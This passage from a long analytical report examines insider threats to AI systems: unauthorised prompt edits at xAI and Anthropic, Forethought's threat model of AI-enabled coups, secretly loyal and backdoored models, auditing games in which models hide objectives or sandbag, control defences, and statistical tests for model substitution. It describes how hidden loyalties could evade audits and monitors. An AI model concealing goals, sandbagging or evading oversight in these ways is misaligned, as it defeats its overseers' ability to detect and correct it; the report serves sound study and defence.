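Suppose an auditor tests Heron's weights in January and finds its political answers balanced. One night in May, an employee adds a sentence to the system prompt. The weights and their hash stay the same, so repeating the January test on them would give the same result, even though customers are now getting different answers. Even an audit of the whole product on 13 May would not have caught the change that xAI reported on the 14th.

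Anthropic says the three changes to Claude Code that spring did not affect its API. Researchers who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have found nothing wrong, although some Claude Code customers were using the same model with a harness that kept discarding its reasoning. A test without a search tool would also have missed Grok's searches for Musk's posts, because the model could not have run them. A test of the complete product could have caught them, as Howard and Willison showed.

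A packaging mistake exposed the employee flag, and users found the other problems by comparing answers, counting citations and inspecting the software on their own computers. No auditor or regulator uncovered any of them. This kind of scrutiny works best on conspicuous faults. If the person who edited Grok's prompt in May had asked for a slight change of emphasis on South African questions only, users might have taken much longer to notice.

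The two cases also involve different kinds of insider advantage. Anthropic's employees had a version that others lacked, and most of its extra instructions were about how to write and check code. The person who changed Grok's prompt altered the version everyone used. This is the more serious danger, because it lets an insider influence people who don't know that anything has changed.

Requiring a second person to approve each change makes this harder. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that the tool's system prompt has an owner who must approve any edit. xAI promised similar reviews after May. Such rules can stop an employee who acts alone, but they don't prevent an instruction the company's leaders want.

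### Whether publishing prompts works

Publishing prompts is meant to let outsiders see such instructions, but xAI's record is mixed. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI partly blamed prompt text telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find this text in the history of the published prompts. The instructions that xAI says Grok ran on were therefore missing from the public record, less than two months after the company promised to publish Grok's prompts. Willison concluded that updating the files by hand was not good enough and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when xAI starts using it.

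The gap does not prove that xAI hid the text on purpose. Publication helped expose the problem, because Willison could compare the company's explanation with an official record. He also relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, which costs subscribers $300 a month, refused to reveal its prompt, but later added that this might be a fault in the interface.

xAI did keep up the practice for some time. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly publishing the full prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that it adds to API requests. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, found that Google DeepMind and Meta published no prompts for their leading systems. In 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry for xAI's collection, still listed it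 about a year after its creation. The listing does not establish that the files are current. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major laboratory to publish the prompts for its chat products, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's collection unless he no longer counted it.

Even an up-to-date prompt file on GitHub cannot prove what a company's servers are running. Users can ask a chatbot to repeat its prompt and compare the answer with the file, but the model may refuse or get the wording wrong. Stronger proof would require attestation that covers the prompt as well as the weights.

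Published prompts may also leave out important products. Anthropic's archive of prompts for its Claude chatbot goes back to July 2024, but *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) noted that the company did not publish the prompt for Claude Code, and compared two versions line by line using the parts that programmers could read while the tool was running. This method could not recover the staff instructions, because Anthropic had deleted them from the public program. Publishing the customers' prompt would not have revealed them either.

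## The argument that exclusive access could let a few people seize power

In the April 2025 Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The researchers acknowledged that the models of the time fell far short of this, so they were predicting a future danger. They worried most about leaders of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers.

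### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy running, and loses power if enough of them refuse to cooperate.

A coup does not need the support of most of the army, however, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Davidson explained why in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risks, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, more soldiers believe it and go along.

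Keeping power is harder. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he added that mass protests limit what coup leaders can do, because soldiers are very reluctant to fire on civilians.

AI that could do all these people's work would make their cooperation unnecessary. Military robots built to obey any order would fire when told to, and AI systems could replace officials who resigned and workers who went on strike. The new ruler could eventually do without the allies who had helped in the coup. But this depends on how people design the machines. Davidson thinks an army of robots trained to uphold the constitution could resist a coup more reliably than human soldiers do.

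### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely:

- Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal to them alone. For example, a president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and nobody might settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing one person's interests, and it could give the same loyalty to the models it helped to build.
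- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help someone seize power. If everyone had equally good AI, opponents could use it to resist.

Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to obtain. A head of state with a private AI adviser could ask how to get obedient robots into the army despite objections, and whether the robots already there would support a coup. A chief executive with the best model for AI research could use it to build a secret loyalty into AI systems that auditors with weaker tools might miss. A secretly loyal model could also create exclusive access by doing its best work for one person and deliberately performing worse for everyone else.

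The researchers illustrate how these dangers combine with a fictional US government project in 2030. The project's director replaces its human researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has that AI hide a loyalty to him in every later system. The army deploys those systems, and combat robots eventually surround the White House on his orders.

Exclusive access might not be enough by itself to seize power. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state who had it would most obviously use it to get loyal AI into the army and the government. The alternative he described, quickly building powerful weapons in automated factories, assumes a great deal about what superintelligent AI could do. Exclusive access is therefore dangerous mainly as a way to gain control of systems that other people depend on.

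### How a company's leaders might do it

When Forethought published the report, employees of AI companies could use helpful-only models, and the public got restricted versions some months later. The researchers expected access to narrow as models became more dangerous, with companies withholding abilities such as advanced hacking from the public and perhaps from most of their staff. But a chief executive could demand an unrestricted, unmonitored version, claiming that it would save time or reduce legal risk, and a head of state could demand one on national security grounds.

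Part of this prediction came true in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, but within months any paying customer could apply for it, and no secret version for a chief executive has been discovered.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the computers used to develop a very advanced model might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. At 100 million copies, an executive who secretly diverted 1% of the company's computing power would have the equivalent of a million very able people working out how to seize power.

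These copies could look for weaknesses in the constitution, write propaganda or break into military computers. Of these abilities, hacking has the most evidence so far, from tests of Mythos Preview. Early studies of persuasion surprised Davidson. He remembered one as placing AI near the top of human commenters on Reddit. He expected skill in political strategy to come later, because a model can learn quickly whether its code works but not whether a political plan does.

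A company's leaders would have exclusive access from the start, whereas a president would have to interfere in the company to get it. But Davidson thinks the next steps would be technically harder for the company. A president can argue in public that the army's robots should obey the commander-in-chief. A chief executive has no such excuse and would have to hide the AI's personal loyalty from employees, customers and the army. If anyone had kept the model's weights, a new test could expose that loyalty years later.

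The army would also use many specialised AI systems, perhaps hundreds, to run different equipment. The company's model would have to build hidden control into all of them without alerting the contractors who review the designs or the security staff who look for foreign spies. Davidson said this might be impossible.

### Why a short lead could become a large one

A company that uses a model for three months before releasing it is three months ahead of the public. The value of that lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Stix and colleagues give an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year, until AI systems that do research raise the figure to nine times. That doubles the company's pace, because a ninefold gain in a year is a threefold gain every six months. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was also a doubling, though it measured overall progress on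 well-specified tasks.

Forethought considers a much faster pace. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone will bring as much progress in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research as three years did before. That would be nine times the old pace.

| Pace of progress | Value of a three-month lead, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 |
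| Twice as fast | 6 |
| Nine times as fast | 27 |

At the highest pace of progress, a four-month lead would be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2, released about three years earlier. By the same estimate, this is less likely than not. Companies could also shorten the lead by releasing models sooner, but they would have the most reason to delay when a model was unusually powerful and needed more testing.

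### Power that outsiders might not see

Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gain such a lead without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders can follow progress by testing public models and by tracking the chips companies buy and the data centres they build. If AI improved itself mainly through better software, a company's internal models could become much stronger on the computers it already had.

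In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may plan to gain power from the start, or begin with ordinary business aims and gradually go further. In the past they would have needed many helpers, some of whom might have objected or kept records. Now the AI can write persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and organise complicated schemes. If the armed forces already depend heavily on AI, the group might eventually hack or otherwise take over automated military systems.

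A company could also gain political power without anyone plotting a coup. Governments might come to rely on its internal AI for advice and important operations until the company had more influence than elected bodies. Regulators might act too slowly to stop this, and workers would have little leverage over a company that hardly needed them.

The scenario is hypothetical, but METR's later work at Anthropic supports one of its premises, that progress inside a company can speed up for reasons that can't be seen in its chip purchases. However, Anthropic let METR investigate, which a company that wanted to hide its progress would not do.

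### Rivals, leaks and other obstacles

Rival companies may be close enough to stop any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. Forethought cites a dataset of the most expensive models to train, in which only four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 but more than twenty appear after that. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling by a factor of three each year, which helps smaller companies catch up. But the researchers thought that rising costs at the frontier, automated research and government control would probably outweigh these trends and leave fewer leading developers.

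So far the 2026 evidence supports the objection, at least in hacking, where OpenAI and Anthropic introduced restricted models within weeks of each other. Davidson accepts that two independent companies would make a coup much harder, because they could inspect each other's models and a person who had corrupted one company's AI would probably not have corrupted the other's. But a rival three months behind offers much less protection if three months bring two years' worth of progress.

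Employees are another obstacle because they might notice a plot and tell someone. Hundreds of people help develop a leading model, and Davidson agreed that a company could not ask all its staff to keep a coup secret. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have already told journalists about their fears over unreleased models.

This protection weakens the most as AI replaces staff. If obedient AI did the research, very few people would know what the company was training its next model to do. Even if employees supervised the rest of the work, a person with wide access could run a secret project. But one person would find it much harder to take control if the company automated its work so that people still oversaw each team and no team could alter the whole system.

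Secret projects also need computing power. Outsiders may be unable to see how a company uses its chips, but a large unexplained job can show up in the company's own records. Diverting 1% of its computing power might escape notice if nobody looked closely, and an executive could perhaps order staff not to look. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use, introduced after the Hugging Face incident, should therefore do more to stop an ordinary employee than someone with authority over the monitoring. The records also offer less protection when fewer people check them.

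The state's more obvious advantage over a company is its army. Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to seize power. Weapons need soldiers to use them, soldiers are loyal to the law, and governments buy from several suppliers. He thinks AI could change both the need for soldiers and the variety of suppliers, if machines replaced soldiers and one company's AI designed all the weapons.

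Most armies would have to change a great deal before their own AI systems could be used in a coup. Forethought describes four ways to use military AI to seize power, and three require the army to have already deployed autonomous weapons: a leader could give orders to systems designed to obey one person, a developer could use a loyalty secretly built into the systems, or an attacker could hack them. The fourth, secretly building a new robot force, would not require the army to have deployed such weapons.

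For now, governments can force AI companies to obey, as when Anthropic complied with the US government's restrictions on Fable and Mythos in June 2026. This makes a coup by an AI company look less likely in the near future. But a government that can decide who uses the best models could also try to keep them for itself, which might give a head of state exclusive access.

Companies also have a commercial reason to share their models, since they earn money by selling access. Stix and colleagues think this reason could weaken once AI can replace a company's own researchers, because using the AI to build the next model may be worth more than selling it, and competitors might buy access to catch up. The AI company Safe Superintelligence has said its one product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests it will keep its earlier models private. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to sell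 access to most of their models' capabilities, so the commercial reason to share is still strong.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, objected that an executive who can train a model to hide its loyalties should worry that the model is also hiding goals of its own. He suggested that even a 5% chance of that might deter someone with a comfortable life.

Davidson doubted that adding a loyalty to a model would make it much more likely to have its own hidden goals if the company had already judged it safe enough to sell. But he conceded that plotters would probably need to spread the model faster than they otherwise would, particularly in the army, and that fear of losing control of it might hold them back. That fear does not depend on how many human staff remain.

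### A 10% estimate

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". His estimate for a takeover by AI itself was about the same. He gave no date by which either might happen.

Davidson thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain at least a little more influence. As evidence of the temptation, he accused Elon Musk of changing Grok's prompts to promote his own political views. This evidence is weaker than Davidson suggested, because xAI blamed the changes of February and May 2025 on people acting without permission, and nobody has shown that Musk ordered them.

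Davidson was less sure about two further steps, that a leader would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty and that the plan would work. He suggested a chance of about 40% for each. Multiplying them gives 16%, which he treated as in the same range as 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or the government.

The result depends heavily on these guesses. If each step had a 20% chance, the result would be 4%, and at 60% it would be 36%. Davidson did not derive the figures from data, and past cases offer little help because coups have been very rare in established democracies. The estimate shows that someone who has studied the question takes the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of whether the true risk is closer to 1% or 30%.

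### Smaller advantages

Unequal access could do harm without a coup, and with much less advanced AI. An investment firm with a better model could judge a company's accounts faster than other investors. One side in a lawsuit could search thousands of documents and find a contradiction that the other side's model had missed. A lobbyist could write a different argument for every member of a legislature. Even a short lead could be valuable in such contests, because the user only has to do better than an opponent.

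The developer could use its lead for its own benefit. Forethought suggests that a leading AI company might buy more chips to stay ahead, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their work. It also notes that some steps that could help prepare a coup closely resemble legal activities such as lobbying, so neither a model nor a person monitoring it could easily tell the difference.

For trading, lobbying and litigation, these advantages are inferred from what better models can do rather than observed. The evidence from 2026 is better for security and biology, where Project Glasswing's partners and Anthropic's own scientists used Mythos for work that others had to do with weaker models. Government decisions made access more unequal, because foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5 later than American ones.

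These cases prove that access was unequal, but not that anyone lost money or suffered an attack as a result. Such harm would be hard to prove. If Heron's maker gave one bank its next model three months early and kept the deal secret, the investors on the other side of the bank's trades would see that they had lost money but not why.

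## Can an audit find a hidden loyalty?

A leader who hid a loyalty in an AI system would have to get it past the people who check the system. Researchers have begun to test whether those checks would work, mostly by planting a secret in a model and asking someone else to find it. Most of the evidence comes from these experiments, because there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone planting a secret loyalty in a commercial model.

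### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a particular word. Whoever plants it decides in advance what the trigger is and what the model then does. A secret loyalty can be much more flexible, because the culprit gives the model a general aim, to advance the interests of some person or organisation (the principal), and leaves the model to work out how.

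Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, propose a programme of research on the subject. They classify loyalties by how broadly they are triggered and how freely the model chooses what to do, according to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Suppose that someone wants Heron to favour a bakery called Crumb:

| | Heron always does the same thing | Heron chooses what to do |
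|---|---|---|
| **Only after a trigger** | When a user types "marmalade", Heron adds a line recommending Crumb | When a user types "marmalade", Heron helps Crumb in any way it can for the rest of the conversation |
| **Whenever Heron sees a chance** | If the user seems hungry, Heron adds the same line | Heron promotes Crumb at any time and by any means |

The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor. In the bottom right corner, Heron might suggest Crumb for a birthday cake and leave a rival off a list of cafés, but show no favouritism when the user seems to be testing it for bias.

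*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that this flexibility makes detection harder because some tools find backdoors by searching for the shortcut that links a trigger to a response, and a flexible loyalty may have no such shortcut. But it must have a principal, and the number of plausible people and organisations is limited. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Auditors could test for each one, but each test would take a lot of work. They can check a suspected trigger by typing it in, but to detect favouritism they have to compare the model's behaviour across many situations and rule out ordinary variation.

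Kwon and colleagues also mention a case that matches Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. But their definition only covers loyalties that somebody caused intentionally. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody did so here, and Grok 4 shows what a loyalty might look like without meeting the definition.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a paper on an experiment in which teams of researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the experiment worked.

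Companies often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a separate AI that scores its answers. The researchers gave a version of Claude the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, even when this did not serve the user. They invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate even where it didn't belong, and taught Claude about them. They then trained it to conceal the objective when asked about it. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, said the project took several months.

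Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could inspect the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and failed despite extensive efforts. VentureBeat gives no exact times, but Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The researchers had trained it to keep the secret as the assistant, but not when imitating a user, and the imaginary user occasionally gave the secret away. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original experiment got relevant information from 1.2% of such attempts, and from 11.4% of attempts with a similar trick. The original researchers also used sparse autoencoders, tools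 that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Some features became active when the model was pursuing its objective, even in response to innocent questions.

### What four teams can show

The result suggests that auditors who can only ask questions are at a serious disadvantage, but four teams are too few to prove it. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The same people cannot repeat the experiment because they now know the answer.

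Anthropic partly solved this problem by using AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single AI auditor solved the same game 13% of the time. Running many at once and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the audited model's training data and interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity.

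The three successful human teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from their success which helped more. Later work suggests that the data may have been decisive. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Auditors who used it without seeing the training data won 12–15% of auditing games, four to five times the rate with other methods. Auditors with the data could find the problem in seconds using a simple keyword search.

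This makes the original result less encouraging for detecting a real loyalty. The researchers had added documents describing the biases to the training data, then let three teams search a sample of it. Someone hiding a real loyalty would try to disguise such documents or keep them from the auditors. The game also included no models without a hidden bias, so it could not show how often auditors would wrongly flag one.

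### Harder and easier games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute included innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three innocent ones odd habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and judged all three innocent models to be sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they were also allowed to retrain the models, they got two out of five right, slightly below the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would average.

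Retraining restored the sandbagging models' full abilities every time, but it also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The game concerned hidden abilities rather than loyalties, and only one team did the auditing. The false accusations still matter for loyalties, because a company that had received several false alarms might ignore a real one.

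Anthropic ran an easier test in January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). It used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not trained to hide it, and two models that were not saboteurs. A researcher working with an AI auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the AI auditor flagged only one of the saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising about 2,100 conversations. The result is reassuring about models that do little to conceal sabotage, but a competent person planting a hidden loyalty would make it subtler.

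*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, used 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour was a loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model with different tools and could make ten guesses at the end. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which fed the model many different openings to continue as plain text. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every answer. The loyalty was much harder to find, and according to the researchers' summary, ordinary questions often failed to bring it out.

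Tools that examined the models' internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools. This seems to contradict the 2025 result, but the AI auditor did not have the training data and often failed to use good evidence that a tool provided. It was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. Access to the weights has other uses. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on AuditBench than any earlier method, using a trained add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a model on a suspected behaviour and measuring how fast it learns, since it should learn faster if it already has the behaviour. Neither method would work through an ordinary chat window.

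*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits based on questions and answers can miss narrow loyalties.

These results limit how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron has a secret loyalty, and auditors then find nothing. If the auditors catch such loyalties 58% of the time, the chance falls to about 4.5%. At 22%, the average success rate across tools on the hardest AuditBench models, it would fall only to 8%. The calculation assumes that the rates for planted behaviours also apply to real loyalties, which nobody has established. Marks told VentureBeat in 2025 that Anthropic could probably catch a hidden objective "in all the cases where this happens", though he warned that this might change. Given the later games, that confidence looks too high for models whose makers are trying to deceive the auditors.

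### Four defences

Because audits miss things, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend combining them with other defences. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes four approaches. They do not grade each one against a culprit who runs the company, but their account of how the defences work suggests the following:

| Defence | What it can catch | If the culprit runs the company |
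|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Break-ins, unapproved changes to weights or data, swapped models | Fails if the leader can override it |
| Data auditing | Planted training material | Fails if the leader can exempt material from checks |
| Model auditing | Suspicious answers or internal activity | Can work if independent auditors get the real model |
| AI control | Harmful actions while the model is in use | Can work if customers run it themselves |

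Infrastructure security protects the computers and procedures a company uses to build and run its models. Staff can compare the hash of the running weights with that of the approved version, and store training data on drives that nobody can rewrite. They can also plant known bad samples to check that the data filters still catch them. These measures work well against an outsider with a stolen password. Hashes help less during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

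Data auditing means tracing where training material came from and removing anything suspicious. Leading models learn from so much text that a filter could catch 99.9% of the planted material and still miss enough to affect the model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect some of the best-disguised material. Filters may do better against a flexible loyalty than against a simple backdoor, because teaching a general aim probably takes more examples, but researchers haven't measured how many more. A leader could also tell staff that the material was legitimate instead of trying to fool the filters.

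Banerjee and Aarne think questioning a model is unlikely on its own to expose a backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty. They want companies to examine the weights as well, throughout training. But a leader could still swap in a disloyal model after the auditors left. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note from Forethought, argues that no auditing technique can solve this problem. Companies would also have to prevent anyone from swapping the weights or the prompt of a widely used model, and ideally keep tamper-proof records of all training data. The note's author suspects that leading companies currently do only the audits.

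AI control assumes that a model may be disloyal and limits the harm it can do. A company can give the model narrow tasks, run it on isolated computers, and monitor its actions and reasoning. These measures can stop a dangerous act even when nobody knows about the loyalty behind it, but they are less useful against slightly biased advice, which looks like ordinary work. A leader could also switch off the company's monitoring or use a monitor with the same loyalty.

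Customers have more independence. A government can run its own controls, and it can buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This works best while no company is far ahead, as does the protection that rival companies offer against a coup.

### Approval by several people and logs nobody can alter

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties. Leaders can often override the company security that a foreign spy would have to get past, present unusual access as a business need, and influence any internal review. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings about leaders without enough accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because it sold cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

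The most useful controls against such a culprit are those that one person cannot override. Suppose that Heron's deployment system will not install new weights until three named people have approved them. Even if the chief executive were one of the three, they would have to deceive, persuade or replace the other two, either of whom could refuse or alert someone outside. Banerjee and Aarne want this kind of approval for deploying a new model, changing training data and updating the data filters. They also want an independent check that the running model is the approved one. A written policy would be weaker than a technical lock, as xAI learned when an employee bypassed its review process to change Grok's prompt.

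The approvers must also be able to make a real choice. Nobody can see a loyalty by looking at a model's weights, so the approvers need the test results and a record of the training data. If the chief executive can dismiss them at will, they may approve whatever they are given, which is a good reason to include someone who answers to the board or works outside the company. The rule would be almost worthless if the company replaced the approvers with AI systems that obey its leader.

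Tamper-proof logs cannot stop a determined leader, but they can preserve evidence when approval fails. Banerjee and Aarne want them to record who approved each model, what tests it passed and how it was supposed to behave. If an auditor with better tools discovers a loyalty years later, investigators could use the log to find out when it entered the model and who was responsible. At least one copy should be kept outside the company so that the leader cannot delete them all.

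The most revealing log entries may be the instructions people give to AI systems. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a culprit will probably use an AI research system to plant the loyalty, and will have to explain the task to it in fairly plain language. People could read those instructions even if the AI's own work had become too complex to follow. This works only if the company logs the instructions given to every internal model, including any version the chief executive uses privately. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures would slow a company's work, which gives its leaders a respectable reason to ask for exceptions.

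## Checking which model is running: statistical tests and hardware attestation

Anyone relying on an audit needs to know whether the company serves customers the version the auditors tested. Outsiders can try to check this by comparing the service's answers with those of a model they trust. If the company cooperates, its hardware can also provide signed evidence of what it is running.

### Comparing two sets of answers

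Language models generate text partly at random, so two services running the same model will often answer a question differently. A tester has to collect many answers from each and judge whether both sets could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treated this as a standard statistical problem, comparing answers from the service under test with answers from a reference, such as a model run from weights that Meta had published.

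Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures whether answers resemble each other more within each set than across the two sets:

MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two answers from the reference, s and s′ are two from the service, E is the average over many pairs, and k measures how alike two answers are. The researchers got good results with a simple k that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the two sources are identical, the MMD is zero.

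For example, a tester might ask each model to name a pet in one word. The reference model answers "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, while the service answers "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%. Two answers from the reference model match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two from the service match 52%, and an answer from the reference model matches one from the service 56%. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

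With only a few answers, chance can push the estimate above zero. To allow for this, the tester can mix the two sets, split them at random and recalculate, perhaps a thousand times. If the original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

In simulations, the researchers altered models by quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected the typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). It also detected a little further training more than half the time.

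The researchers then tested 31 services that nine companies ran in summer 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's services passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. The researchers published their code so that others could repeat the work.

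A failed test does not reveal the cause, because quantized weights, a watermark or a faulty setting can all change the answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that would do so.

### What text alone can miss

A provider that wants to cheat can make detection much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods against such a provider. In earlier work, classifiers had told different models apart by their text about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one family about 80% of the time. When the same kind of classifier had to tell a model from its quantized copy, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

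Asking the models to identify themselves did not help much either. Their answers usually gave the right family and developer but almost never the right size or precision, and a one-line system prompt could often make them identify as something else.

The equality test also did worse than in the original paper. Its power stayed below 20% for quantized versions of three smaller models. For two larger models, its power fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, when the provider used the quantized version for only 20% of requests.

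Log probabilities, which record how likely a model assigned each token to be, give a much clearer signal. But the provider has to reveal them, and the tester needs the model's weights to calculate what they should be. In March 2025 OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none. A cheating provider could also recognise benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those.

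Tests published in 2026 are more sensitive. *KBF* (2026) describes one that uses questions about facts near the limit of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, across 16 services, with no false alarms in 16 control tests.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked services for random numbers and strings, because each model has its own biases in choosing them. When a provider sent 30% of requests to a different model, their test detected this 85% of the time on average, counting only pairs of models that it could distinguish well. If the researchers had already studied the substitute, they could estimate its share of requests to within four percentage points. But the test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to offer the same model, so a customer would learn little from it about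 which providers were cheating. The researchers attributed these flags to differences in numerical precision and software.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest differences from substitution. An honest provider may choose an unusual temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random) or add a default system prompt, which shifts all the answers a little. A substitute instead tends to produce individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. Using the claimed model's weights, the tester gives each answer a score:

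z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The tester then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the overall shift. The service fails the test if too many answers still score above 3.

On 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. An audit took 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The table gives the share of audits that caught a service claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, but sending some ordinary user requests to another model.

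| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows concern the same older model, so the way a provider runs a substitute can determine whether the test detects it. These rows are also the most relevant to a safety audit, because a company that secretly swapped variants would probably use a close relative of the audited model rather than a competitor's model.

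There is good evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and examined 24 models sold by three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers stress that a fingerprint match supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it or show intent.

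That study used the official API as its reference. All of these methods need a trustworthy reference to compare the service with, and outsiders do not always have one. They have the weights of Llama and Qwen, but not Heron's. They could use Heron's official API to catch a reseller who passed off a cheap model as Heron, but if Heron's maker had swapped the model, the API would serve the swapped model too.

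They could still compare Heron with itself at an earlier date. Gao and colleagues point out that an API can be tested this way, which would reveal drift. Brundage and colleagues include a statistical comparison of the audited and deployed models in the second of their four audit levels, which they expected to become feasible by the middle of 2026.

### The chance of finding a rare variant

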